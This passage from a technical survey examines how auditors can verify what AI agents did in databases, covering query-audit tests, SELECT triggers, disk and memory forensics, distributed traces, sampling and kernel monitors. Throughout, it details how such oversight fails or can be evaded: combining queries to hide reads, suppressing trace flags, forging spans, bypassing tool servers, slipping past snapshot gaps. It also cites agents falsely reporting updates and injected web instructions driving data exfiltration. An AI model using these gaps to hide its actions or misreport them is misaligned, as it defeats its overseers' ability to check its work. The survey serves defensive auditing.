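The system checks each query separately. An agent could ask for the total salary of a department, then for the total without one employee, and subtract to get that employee's salary. The log would contain both queries, but only the first would count as a use of that employee's salary. The audit would not show that the two queries together revealed the exact figure. The researchers also chose to log only queries from committed transactions, so their log would miss any read in a transaction that later rolled back.

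### Testing the query as written

Agrawal and colleagues handle only queries with a fairly simple structure. *Efficient auditing for complex SQL queries* (Kaushik and Ramamurthy, 2011) covers more complicated ones, which may contain other queries. A patent application by the same two researchers, *Auditing Queries Using Query Differentials* (Ramamurthy and Shiriraghav, 2012), sets out the removal test in the form given above. (The application lists Kaushik by his first name, misspelled.) It applies the test to the query exactly as the user wrote it, so under MAX only the salary of 90 counts.

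One of their examples is a query that lists customers with at least ten orders. One customer has placed five. Removing one of those orders doesn't change the result, so the query hasn't accessed it. Under an older and stricter approach, an order counts as accessed if removing it could change the result in some possible database. All five orders would then count, because the customer could have had exactly ten. Ramamurthy and Shiriraghav object that for queries that contain other queries, no general method can decide whether a row counts in this stricter sense.

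They also describe a way to defeat their test. An attacker who suspects that a customer named John Doe has a credit rating of 700 subtracts 700 from every customer's rating and adds up the results, then repeats the sum without John Doe. If his rating is 700, he contributes zero to the first sum, so the two sums are equal and the attacker has confirmed the guess. But removing his row changes neither sum, so the audit finds that nobody read it.

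They answer that an attacker who doesn't already know the rating takes a risk. If the rating were 600, removing the row would change the first sum and the audit would flag the query. They conclude that no attack is free of risk. That is reassuring if an attacker needs many guesses, since most would leave a trace, but less so if the attacker has good reason to expect a particular value and only wants to confirm it.

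Running every logged query twice would be slow, so the application includes shortcuts. If a query for all orders since the start of 1997 didn't access a particular order, a query for orders since 1998 can't have accessed it either, so the auditor needn't run the second query. The application also suggests using the database's transaction log to restore the data to its state at the time of each query. Auditors may therefore need a complete record of writes to establish what an agent read.

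An auditor should choose the test based on the accusation. To find out whose salaries an agent used, the auditor should follow Agrawal and colleagues and count all three. The removal test is better for tracing an error in an agent's answer because it identifies the rows that could have caused the error.

### Triggers that respond to reads

Auditors apply these tests after the event. *SELECT triggers for data auditing* (Fabbri, Ramamurthy and Kaushik, 2013) proposed having the database respond to reads as they happen. Ordinary triggers can log changes to sensitive data but don't react to a SELECT. In *AUDITING OF SQL QUERIES USING SELECT TRIGGERS* (Fabbri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy, 2014), the database checks whether a query accessed sensitive data and, once the query has finished, carries out the trigger's action, such as writing a log entry. An auditor would then have an entry about the data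 as well as the text of the query.

Wagner and colleagues object that a malicious user could avoid a SELECT trigger by reading the data through a temporary view, or could use triggers to remove the evidence. The first objection may not apply to every product. HCL Software's database documentation, *Select triggers*, states that queries on a view can activate a trigger on the underlying table.

The same page nonetheless warns that these triggers "are not reliable for auditing" and tells administrators not to use them for it. An access could go unrecorded if administrators limit a trigger to certain columns, because the trigger then fires only if the query asks for one of them in its output. Suppose a company puts such a trigger on the salary column and an agent asks for the names of everyone who earns over 80. The reply contains no salaries, so the trigger doesn't fire, although the agent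 has learned that each person on the list earns over 80.

### Recovering hidden activity from disk and memory

Each of these methods depends on a log or a trigger that an administrator can disable. Wagner and colleagues looked for traces that remain after that happens. Their system, DBDetective, copies the database's files and memory and reconstructs the contents from the raw pages, without querying the database. It then compares the results with the audit log and reports anything that the logged statements don't account for.

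Deletions leave the clearest traces, because many databases only mark a deleted row and leave its contents in place until new data overwrites them. In one of the researchers' examples, the audit log contains two deletions, one of all customers in Chicago and one of all customers whose names begin with "Chris". The deleted rows recovered from storage belong to Christine in Chicago, Christopher in Seattle and Thomas in Austin. Neither logged deletion could have removed Thomas's row, so at least one deletion is missing from the log.

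Inserted rows likewise need a matching INSERT. The system treats an update as a deletion followed by an insertion, and looks for an old and a new row that share values such as the primary key. It can check only updates that set a column to a fixed value, so it couldn't match a logged statement that raised every price by 10%.

The researchers tested the method on MySQL with a table of 100,000 rows. They deleted two rows with one statement and erased it from the log, then deleted ten others with a second statement that they left in. DBDetective recovered all twelve rows but flagged only one of the two hidden deletions, because the other row happened to satisfy the condition in the logged statement. The flagged row was enough to show that the log was incomplete, but not to tell an auditor everything the hidden statement had deleted.

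Evidence of a deleted row can survive in a table's indexes even after the row is overwritten. After finding a deleted row, the researchers inserted a new one with the same primary key. Two of the table's indexes still held values from the old row, and DBDetective used them to reconstruct part of it. In a similar test on Oracle, they hid a deletion and then ran repeated rounds of ten deletions and twenty insertions. The deleted row survived the first two rounds and disappeared in the third, but the indexes still held enough of it to reveal the missing log entry. These traces last until the index is rebuilt.

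Reads leave evidence in memory, where databases keep recently used pages. After a query scanned a table of 1,284 pages in PostgreSQL, the researchers found 32 of them in memory, all from the end of the table's file. They then scanned a much larger table and found 32 pages from each table in memory. If such pages are in memory but the audit log contains no query that would have scanned the table, somebody has probably read it without leaving an entry.

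Pages in an index can narrow this down. If the server has loaded the part of a city index that runs from Chicago to Detroit, a query has probably searched for a city in that range. The auditor still can't tell which city it was, and the pages don't identify the user. An unlogged read is also easy to miss in a busy table, because any logged query that would have loaded the same pages explains them. If staff search for customers in Dallas all day, an agent's unlogged search for the same city won't stand out.

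Timing also matters because new pages gradually replace old ones in memory. Wagner and colleagues expect to detect most activity if somebody copies the memory as often as the database replaces its contents. Copying 2.5 GB took about 31 seconds. Analysing files on disk was much slower, at 1.1 MB per second on a machine with a magnetic drive, so a terabyte would take more than ten days. The method is therefore more useful for investigating a few suspicious tables than for checking everything an agent does.

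Auditors also need access to the server's disk and memory, and the database must be a type the tools support. *Establishing Independent Audit Mechanisms for Database Management Systems*, an outline of further work by the same research group, limits the tools to relational databases that store data row by row. This rules out many data warehouses, which store data by column. Managed services such as Amazon Aurora don't give customers access to the underlying machine, so a company whose agents use one would have to ask the provider to do the analysis.

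## What distributed traces show and miss

Stored data can show that invoice 4711 changed, and an audit log can show which account changed it, but neither usually identifies the agent session responsible. Distributed tracing can identify the session because it follows a single request from program to program. Engineers developed it to find out why large services were slow or failing. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) credits two earlier systems for the method. X-Trace passed identifying data across protocols and software components, and Google's Dapper showed that low-overhead tracing could reconstruct a request's path through a large service.

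### One request from the agent to the database

Suppose a user asks an agent called billing_agent to mark invoice 4711 as paid, and the agent reaches the database through a separate tool server. The harness and the tool server both use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing that comes with software libraries. The trace builds up as follows:

1. The harness generates a trace ID and opens a span for the whole run.
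2. It opens a second span for the model call and closes it when the model replies with a tool call.
3. It opens a third span for the tool call, then sends the request to the tool server with the trace ID and the span's own ID attached.
4. The tool server opens a span with the same trace ID and records the harness's span as its parent.
5. The database client, a library inside the tool server, opens a span, sends the UPDATE and closes the span when the database replies.
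6. The harness gives the result to the model in another model call and closes the span for the run.

Each program sends its finished spans to a collection service, which uses the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree:

```
Span                               Written by     Duration
invoke_agent billing_agent         harness        4,310 ms
├─ chat                            harness        1,920 ms
├─ execute_tool update_invoice     harness           64 ms
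│  └─ tools/call update_invoice    tool server       41 ms
│     └─ UPDATE invoices           tool server       12 ms
└─ chat                            harness        2,280 ms
```

Every span has a start time, an end time, a status and descriptive fields such as the tool's name. *A^2E* (2026), which describes an auditing system for agents, points out that separate spans let a reader locate a delay or failure and see where two runs diverged.

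In step 3, the IDs travel inside the request. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between agents and tool servers. An MCP request for the invoice would include these lines:

```json
"method": "tools/call",
"params": {
  "name": "update_invoice",
  "arguments": { "id": 4711, "status": "paid" },
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-4f2a91c07be84d13a6c5027f9e3b18d4-b7d3190c52ae84f6-01"
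  }
}
```

The `traceparent` value is the trace context. Its four parts are the format's version, the trace ID, the ID of the sending span and a flag. Here the flag is 01, which indicates that the harness is recording the trace.

The trace usually stops at the database client. The database receives SQL without trace context unless the client adds it, for instance in a SQL comment.

### Finding the session behind a statement

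Tracing is most useful to an auditor when many agents share one database account or connection pool. In the audit log, two agents' statements look like one user's work, but they would have different trace IDs, and an auditor could follow each statement back through its trace to the tool call, agent and conversation that led to it.

Operating system records have a similar weakness. Wong and Chen note that a process ID doesn't show whether the process belongs to an agent, a sub-agent, a tool or unrelated work, and that a sub-agent may share a process with its parent.

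A trace can also show where a delegated task came from. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that traces groups of agents. When a planning agent hands work to a coding agent, the tool records two linked spans, one for sending the message and one for receiving it. Each span contains the IDs of both agents.

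The latest version of MCP makes trace context more important because it removes the session ID that every request used to carry. This change lets any copy of a tool server handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server also must not assume that requests arriving over one connection belong to one conversation. An auditor who used to group a tool server's log entries by session ID can group them by trace ID instead.

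### The state of the standards

Traces are easier to search if every program uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of these names, called semantic conventions. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include `invoke_agent` for an agent run and `execute_tool` for a tool call. Developers who follow them also record the agent's name and the conversation's ID whenever these are available.

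OpenTelemetry's agent conventions are still unfinished. According to Greptime (2026), a software company, each release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, and 1.39 added names for MCP. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the agent and MCP conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository had no official release as of 21 August and that the agent conventions still had the status "Development".

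Older tracing libraries may also use different field names from newer ones. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose libraries follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default. OpenTelemetry's *Releases* show that version 1.26.0 also changed database spans. It renamed the field for SQL text from `db.statement` to `db.query.text`, added a field for parameters and deprecated the field for the database user. An auditor who searches only the new SQL text field would miss spans from older libraries. Spans from newer libraries may lack the account name that would help match them to the audit log.

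The rules for trace context in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are more settled. The version of 28 July 2026 reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for it. Several libraries already used these names, and according to an MCP proposal, traces would break if other libraries chose different ones. The specification sets the format of the values but doesn't require anyone to send them.

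All four of the project's main software libraries supported the new version on the day of its release, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. But a company that installs one of them won't necessarily get any traces. Kludex (2026), who submitted a change adding tracing to MCP's Python library, explains that the tracing code runs but records no spans until the user configures OpenTelemetry.

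### What a database span proves

The last span in the invoice example might contain the following:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | UPDATE invoices |
| Database | finance |
| Query text | UPDATE invoices SET status = $1 WHERE id = $2 |
| Start and duration | 14:02:11.893, 12 ms |
| Status | No error |

This trace entry proves that instrumented code in the tool server reported sending the statement and getting an error-free reply 12 milliseconds later. The database neither wrote the entry nor checked it.

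The span would look the same if the UPDATE had matched no rows or the transaction had later rolled back. Conversely, the client would record an error if the commit succeeded but the reply got lost.

A program can also record a span for something that never happened. OpenTelemetry's libraries accept whatever name, times and fields the calling code supplies, so a few lines of code could produce a database span without contacting a database. Wong and Chen point out that a developer can put almost any fact in a span, but this doesn't make the span independent evidence of that fact.

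Even when no one has falsified a trace, it can show a successful operation with the wrong content. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused faults in five agent applications, one of which wrote and ran SQL, and collected 275 traces. One type of fault altered a tool's reply, and could be recognized by comparing the output with that of a fault-free run of the same task. In another, a safety check recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked. Given one trace at a time, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the right type of fault in only 24.8% of cases.

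How much a span adds to the agent's own account depends on who wrote it:

| Writer | What it observed | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool call it sent and the reply it received | Independent of the model, if the agent can't alter the harness, but not of the harness itself |
| Separately run tool server | The request it received and its own call to the database | Independent of the agent and harness, if neither can control the server |
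| Data system | The statement it received and executed | Independent of the agent, harness and tool server, but not of the data system's administrator |

A span from the data system would be comparable to an audit log entry with a trace ID attached. It would be much stronger evidence than a span from the database client, even if both used the same field names.

Two spans can also appear to come from separate programs when they don't. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can trace both sides of an MCP call. But with the older 1.x versions of MCP's Python library, it traces the server side only when the tool server runs in the same process as the client. An auditor might treat the matching spans as independent records, although one process produced both.

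The names in a request don't prove who sent it. MCP's specification warns against relying on client and server names for security decisions, because they are self-reported and the protocol doesn't verify them. Trace IDs have the same weakness because they don't authenticate the sender. A harness could attach another session's trace ID to its own request, and a tool server that was working correctly would then record the resulting update under the wrong session.

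### Where spans go missing

A trace contains only the operations that someone arranged to record. With llmmas-otel, developers mark the agent steps, tool calls and model calls they want to trace, and anything they leave unmarked gets no span. If the agent bypasses the tool server, the server has no record of the operation either.

Traces can also miss what a program does after a tool starts it. Suppose an agent uses a shell tool to run `python fix_invoices.py`, and the script updates 300 invoices. The trace would show one successful tool call with the script's name. The 300 updates would appear in that trace only if the script had its own tracing and the shell tool passed it the trace context.

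In other cases the spans exist but aren't connected. Wong and Chen give the example of W&B Weave, a tracing product that can record both sides of an MCP call but can't join them unless the trace context passes from one side to the other. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a group of agents that each write traces to their own log. To follow one request, a reader has to join the logs of every agent the request reached.

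Message queues cause similar trouble. *Return on Investment Driven Observability* (2023) notes that passing trace context through them is tricky and that parent-child links may not make sense there. For example, one program may pick up a message long after the sender has finished. For such cases, OpenTelemetry provides span links, which connect two spans without making one the parent of the other. If the context gets lost on the way, a search for the original trace ID will find the agent's request but not the update it caused, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the update never happened.

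Spans can also disappear after a program creates them. Programs usually hold finished spans in a memory buffer and send them in batches. They may discard spans when the buffer is full, and they lose any unsent spans if they crash. A span missing from the middle of a trace can be detected because its children still contain its ID. The database span normally has no children, so the rest of the trace would not reveal that it was missing.

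Other spans lack the details an auditor needs, often because developers want to keep private data out of them. OpenTelemetry omits the messages sent to and from the model unless someone opts in. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can optionally store a short preview of a tool call's arguments or a SHA-256 digest of them. As with Sello's receipts, a digest helps only an auditor who has the arguments from another record. A span that contains placeholders without their values is as incomplete as an audit log entry without parameters.

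There is little evidence on how complete agent traces are in practice. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, lists 26 benchmarks and datasets, none of which evaluates the whole chain of records from an agent's run. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) reports that 3,669 of 3,671 tool calls (99.95%) in a collection of real agent logs had a matching result, and that the other two came at the end of a file. This shows only that the logs were internally consistent, because a call that was never logged wouldn't count as unmatched. The tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs came to light only through an outside record.

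### How sampling hides an action

Busy services often keep only a fraction of their traces. In head sampling, the system decides at the start of each request whether to record it. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) describes random selection at a fixed rate, such as 5%, as a common approach. If the rate is p, the chance of missing all of n independently sampled traces is:

```
(1 − p)^n
```

Sampling at a rate of 1% misses any given trace 99% of the time. If an agent made 50 unauthorised updates, each in a separate trace, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99^50, or about 61%.

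| Sampling rate | Chance of missing one trace | Chance of missing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 61% |
| 5% | 95% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% |

The last column assumes 50 separate traces. An agent that makes all 50 updates in a single run may produce only one trace, which head sampling keeps or discards as a whole. In that case, a 1% sampling rate leaves a 99% chance of missing all 50 updates.

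A missing trace is therefore almost no evidence that nothing happened. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that an agent did or didn't run an update. If only 1% of traces are kept and the auditor finds none for the update, the probability that the agent ran it falls only from 50% to 49.7%.

The harness may also control whether other services record the request. Many services follow the flag in the trace context they receive, so a harness that sets it to 00 can stop the tool server from keeping a trace. An operator can prevent this by configuring the tool server to ignore the flag and use its own sampling rule.

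In tail sampling, the system collects every span and decides which traces to keep once the request has finished. It can keep every trace that contains an error, or every trace in which an agent wrote to the invoices table. Whoever writes the sampling rule has to anticipate what an auditor will want. An agent may falsely report an update without any error or delay, so a rule that keeps only failed or slow requests would discard the trace.

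Tail sampling also takes more resources to run. *An Online Probabilistic Distributed Tracing System* (2024) explains that it reduces storage but not the work of producing and sending spans. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) notes that all the spans of a trace have to reach the same machine, which holds them in memory until the trace is complete. If the operator adds or removes machines, some traces may be incomplete. Tail sampling is harder with agents because a single run can last for hours.

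*The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) tested both methods under load, with certain unusual requests marked as worth keeping. Head sampling at 1% caught about 1% of the marked requests and used at most 1.4 MB of network traffic per second. Tail sampling caught nearly all of them at 1,000 requests per second, but it used up to 78 MB per second and reduced the service's peak capacity by 14% compared with head sampling. At peak load, 98.8% of the traces tail sampling captured were incoherent, and it caught fewer usable traces of the marked requests than head sampling did. The paper's own system, Hindsight, caught at least 99% of the marked requests at every load.

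A company may also keep only some of the spans in each trace, as *Trace Sampling 2.0* proposes. An auditor then can't assume that a trace is complete, so the absence of an UPDATE span is weak evidence that no update ran, unless the company always keeps database spans.

Keeping every trace can be expensive for a large web service. *Mint* (2024) reports that five services at Alibaba used an average of 7,639 GB a day to store traces. It proposes keeping the essential information from unsampled traces instead of throwing them away.

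Agents usually generate far fewer requests than a service of that size. Zhang, Li and colleagues counted 64 spans in a typical run of their SQL application, and one long span from their traces had 13,802 characters. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would produce 640,000 spans, which would take up only about 9 GB before compression even if every span were that long. Many companies could therefore keep every agent trace while sampling their ordinary web traffic.

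## What kernel-level monitoring shows and misses

A monitor in the operating-system kernel can record some of what a trace misses, such as the actions of a script like `fix_invoices.py` that has no tracing. It can do this because every program on the machine depends on the kernel to start other programs, open files and use the network. The monitor shows much less about what happens inside a database.

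### System calls, Linux audit and eBPF

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, which checks the program's permissions, does the work and returns a result. The invoice script would make hundreds of system calls, including these:

| System call | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| execve | Run a program | python3 fix_invoices.py |
| openat | Open a file | fix_invoices.py, for reading |
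| connect | Open a network connection | 10.0.3.12, port 5432 |
| sendto | Send data | 214 bytes |
| recvfrom | Receive data | 96 bytes |

The Linux audit subsystem, which is part of the kernel, can log these calls. An administrator chooses which ones with rules such as this:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F uid=1001 -k agent-net
```

The rule makes the kernel log every connect call by account 1001 and label the entry "agent-net". Each entry includes the time, the process ID, the program, the account and whether the call succeeded. The kernel places the entries in a buffer, and a background program writes them to disk.

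*Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing real-time systems, measured how much auditing slows a program down. The test program made a very simple system call 1,000 times, requesting its own process ID each time. Auditing added at most just under 100 microseconds per call, so 10,000 audited calls would take about one extra second at most. When the buffer was full and the kernel dropped the entry, the delay was no more than 20 microseconds. A machine losing audit entries may therefore run faster than one recording them all. The kernel counts lost entries, so an auditor can tell that some are missing, but not what they contained.

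eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, a paper on tracking the files and processes that agents use, explain how it works. An administrator attaches a program to a particular event, such as the start of a process. Before loading the program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory improperly. The program then runs every time the event occurs. It can ignore events that don't matter, keep notes between events, and pass selected details to an ordinary program for storage. eBPF programs can also attach to functions in ordinary software, which makes it possible to read data before encryption.

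If the agent and harness run under ordinary accounts, records from either tool are independent of them. However, *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) points out that both tools work at the level of system calls and can't relate those calls to the agent's own actions.

### One query on the agent's machine

Suppose the script marks invoice 4711 as paid. Leaving out the messages that set up the encryption, a kernel monitor on the agent's machine might record:

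```
14:02:11.871  pid 5120  python3  connect   10.0.3.12:5432
14:02:11.893  pid 5120  python3  sendto    214 bytes
14:02:11.905  pid 5120  python3  recvfrom  96 bytes
```

Port 5432 is PostgreSQL's usual port, so the script probably contacted the database. The record doesn't show the SQL, so a SELECT, an UPDATE or a statement that the server rejected could all produce similar lines. The database client encrypted the SQL before calling sendto, but it would be missing even without encryption, because the Linux audit log records the data's memory address and length, not its contents.

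A query doesn't always open a new connection. If a tool server uses a connection pool, it may have connected to the database hours before the query. A monitor that logs only connect calls would then have no entry for the query.

These records are more useful for detecting when an agent bypasses the tool server. If a company requires its agents to use that server, a connection to the database from any other process on the agent's machine is suspicious, even if nobody can read the queries. The auditor can look in the database's audit log for statements from the same address at the same time. The absence of such connections in the kernel records is good evidence that the agent didn't contact the database directly from that machine, provided that the rules covered every account it could use, the kernel lost no entries, and the agent couldn't go through a proxy or use a connection that was already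 open.

### The same query on the database server

PostgreSQL runs a separate server process for each connection. An auditor often can't follow a query by watching that process read and write files, because much of the work happens in memory or in other processes.

According to PostgreSQL's *Resource Consumption* page, the server keeps recently used pages in shared memory, typically 128 MB by default. If the page with invoice 4711 is already there, the server can read it without a system call to open or read a file, and the kernel monitor would record only the encrypted request and reply. An auditor who expected a file read for every query would therefore reject many true reports.

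If the page isn't in shared memory, the server makes a system call to read it. The kernel may have its own copy in memory, so even this call doesn't prove that anything came from the disk. The call also reads at least a whole page, which may contain dozens of invoices, so it doesn't show which one the agent requested.

In recent versions of PostgreSQL, the process that reads the file may not be the one that handles the agent's connection. *All Your GUCs in a Row* explains that PostgreSQL 18 by default hands eligible reads to a pool of worker processes. According to credativ (2025), a PostgreSQL support company, the pool has three workers by default, and the processes handling connections send them requests through a queue in shared memory. During a scan of a large table, a kernel monitor might therefore show a worker reading the file but not which session requested the data.

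Writes are also hard to attribute. The disk write at commit may include changes from other sessions, because it covers everything in the transaction log up to that point. The changed page usually reaches the table's own file later, when a background process writes it.

Sometimes the server process for an unrelated connection writes the page to free memory. Suppose a reporting program runs a large query just after billing_agent updates the invoice. The reporting program's server process might write the changed page to disk, and the kernel record would then show the wrong session writing to the invoices file.

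A monitor could instead attach to trace points in PostgreSQL itself. pgEdge's *Dynamic Tracing* page, a copy of part of the PostgreSQL manual, lists trace points for the start and commit of a transaction. With these, a monitor could record a commit in the process that handled it, but only if PostgreSQL was compiled with them. The transaction number they provide is local to the session and differs from the one in the change stream. The transaction log is usually a simpler source for confirming a lasting write.

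### Reading messages before encryption

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that can read an agent's encrypted traffic with its model. Programs that use TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic, often rely on a library such as OpenSSL. These programs pass readable data to the library's SSL_write function for encryption and get decrypted data from SSL_read. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to both functions and copies the readable text. It also records process starts, file opens and network connections.

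AgentSight uses three clues to match the model's responses with the system calls that follow:

- The process must be the agent or one of its descendants.
- The action should happen soon after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Filenames, web addresses or commands in the response should match the details of the system call.

If a response contains `python fix_invoices.py` and a child of the harness runs that command 40 milliseconds later, the two probably belong together. These clues don't prove cause and effect, although Zheng and colleagues write that they definitively establish it. Two sub-agents in one harness could run the same command within half a second of each other, and the monitor might match one of the commands to the wrong response. If the script waited ten minutes before updating the database, the update would fall outside the monitor's time window for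 matching.

A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour. Zheng and colleagues tried this in three case studies. In the first, hidden instructions on a web page made an agent send an outside server a system file that lists the machine's accounts. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the model identified the attack. In the second, an agent kept repeating a failed search, and in the third, six agents delayed one another by locking files. The monitor produced useful explanations in all three, but the researchers didn't measure how often it matched events correctly or raised false alarms.

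The same technique can reveal database queries. *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF*, a post by the monitoring software vendor Coroot, shows a service's MySQL queries even though its connection is encrypted. A monitor could also capture the server's reply. For the invoice, `UPDATE 1` followed by `COMMIT` would be good evidence that the database had confirmed the change. This evidence would be stronger than a span from the database client because the client wouldn't have produced it.

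### Following work through files and sockets

AgentSight watches an agent's descendant processes, so it can miss later steps of the agent's work when an unrelated program carries them out. Suppose billing_agent writes a list of corrections to a file, and the system's scheduler starts a job that night to load the file into the database. The job isn't a descendant of the agent, and it runs long after the model's response.

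Agent-Warden, the system that Cui and colleagues built, handles this by attaching markers to processes and files. Every process that belongs to the agent starts with a marker, which then spreads by four rules:

1. A process passes its marker to any process it starts.
2. A marked process passes its marker to any file it writes, and the file keeps the marker if somebody renames it.
3. A marked file passes its marker to any process that reads it.
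4. A marked process passes its marker to its parent when it exits.

Let τ be 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one. If an event carries influence from i to j, the new value for j is:

```
τ_j(new) = τ_j(old) OR τ_i(old)
```

For the file of corrections, the markers would change as follows:

| Event | Agent | File | Nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
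| The agent writes the file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The job reads the file | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor could then see that the agent may have influenced what the job did, but couldn't be sure from the marker alone, because a process never loses its marker. If the job later loaded another file from the accounting department, Agent-Warden would mark that work too. The fourth rule can also spread markers too widely. Cui and colleagues note that when a child process exits, its parent may be systemd, which starts most services on many Linux machines, instead of the process that started the child. If systemd received a marker, the first rule would pass it to services unrelated to the agent.

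Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden with a fixed scenario in which an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two marker-storage methods and two machines. Langfuse, a tool for tracing AI applications, recorded the agent's side of the same task but not the unrelated program's. The researchers knew the correct chain and checked the results by hand. The test therefore shows that Agent-Warden works reliably in this scenario, but not how many false links it would produce on a busy server.

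The markers are in memory, so they disappear if the machine restarts or the kernel removes the file's entry from its cache. Either could happen before the nightly job runs. Agent-Warden also records only successful operations, so it wouldn't show that an agent had tried to open a forbidden file. It doesn't follow network connections, so it would record the nightly job but not what the job sent to the database.

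*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with AgentSight's method of reading encrypted messages. It gives each new, independent prompt its own ID, so that unrelated tasks don't merge, and links that ID to any earlier one. The ID spreads through processes, files and network sockets, the endpoints that programs use to communicate. An auditor could therefore trace the nightly job back to the prompt that led to the file, and not just to the agent.

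AgentLoupe gives a process a file's ID as soon as the process opens the file, whereas Agent-Warden waits until the process has read from it. AgentLoupe could therefore link the agent to a program that opened the file of corrections and closed it without reading it.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe in two case studies with Claude Code. In one, an agent scheduled a malicious script, and AgentLoupe traced the script's later network connection back to the original request. In the other, one session left a harmful instruction in a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file. The researchers describe its coverage as complete and its links as definitive, but acknowledge they haven't measured how often it misses a link or creates a false one.

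None of these systems can follow information through a database row. The kernel handles the file that contains the invoices table and has no separate record of invoice 4711. Even if the database ran on the agent's machine, a label on that file would apply to everyone who used the table. If one agent wrote instructions into a customer record and another agent read them, an auditor would need the database's own records to connect the write to the read.

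The developers of each system also measured how much it slowed down other work:

| System | Test | Repetitions | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three programming tasks with Claude Code | 3 per task | 0.4–4.9% |
| Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of starting processes and using files | 90 | 0.2–3.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Three programming tasks with Claude Code | 5 per task | 4.5–8.0% |

Bao and colleagues also tested AgentSight and measured an overhead of 1.7 to 4.5%, close to its developers' figures. Small differences in the programming tests may not mean much, because an agent can take a different number of steps each time. In one comparison, a task finished 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe's basic monitoring than with no monitoring.

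### What periodic snapshots miss

eBPF normally requires administrator rights. The documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the open-source release, says that without them the tool's live view uses snapshots of the running processes and the agent's own session files. The session files aren't independent records, and snapshots can easily miss a short process.

Suppose a monitor takes a snapshot every I milliseconds, and a process that runs for d milliseconds starts at a random time. The probability that at least one snapshot includes the process is:

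```
P = min(1, d / I)
```

With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, the chance of catching a 50-millisecond process is 50/500, or 10%. Even if an agent started 20 such processes at unrelated times, the snapshots would have a 12% chance of missing all of them. Similarly, if the script's network connection stayed open only for the 12 milliseconds that its update took, a snapshot would catch it 2.4% of the time.

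Wong and Chen measured this effect in ExecWeave, their system for combining agent traces with operating-system records. Its portable collector takes snapshots of processes and connections so that it can run on Windows, macOS and Linux. In the Linux test, a program started a short-lived process at varying points between snapshots, 30 times for each combination of process lifetime and snapshot interval. The prediction in this table uses the formula and the measured median lifetime.

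| Median lifetime | Snapshot interval | Predicted detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 60% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 57% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 70% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 43% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 100% |

The prediction falls within the study's 95% margin of uncertainty in every row but the first. Small delays in taking a snapshot matter more at a 20-millisecond interval, and Wong and Chen note that such delays can widen the gap between observations. The measured lifetime also includes the time taken to start the process and notice that it had ended, so the process may have been visible for less time than was measured.

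A missed process can also cause a false match, because ExecWeave links a command to a process whenever it finds exactly one candidate.

Taking frequent snapshots also slowed programs down considerably. Wong and Chen tested this by running, with and without the collector, a workload that repeatedly wrote and read files and also started other processes.

| Rounds of file work | Median time without the collector | Median time with the collector | Median increase |
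|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| 4,000 | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| 20,000 | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The highest percentage is partly due to the time the collector takes to start and stop, which matters most in a very short test. But the added time grew from about 0.4 seconds to 2.6 seconds, so the collector also slowed the work while it ran.

The developers' figures for the time ExecWeave and AgentSight add aren't directly comparable, because AgentSight's test tasks included waiting for a model's responses, which makes the added time a smaller share of the total. Agent-Warden's test is closer to ExecWeave's, since it also involved many file operations and new processes, and the increase there was at most 3.5%. ExecWeave's collector repeatedly checks what is running, while an eBPF program runs when an event occurs and can discard irrelevant events inside the kernel.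 A process can't escape eBPF monitoring just by ending quickly, although the monitor can still lose the event later.

ExecWeave can also use strace, a Linux tool that follows a program's system calls, to link file and network activity to particular processes. The portable collector can report that a file changed, but not which process changed it. Wong and Chen didn't include strace in their main comparison, so the percentages above don't apply to it.

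### Other blind spots

A kernel monitor covers only the machine it runs on. If an agent uses a hosted tool server, a monitor on the agent's machine can show that the agent contacted the server, but not which database the server then queried. Customers of a managed service such as Amazon Aurora can't install a monitor on the database server, so they have to use the provider's audit records.

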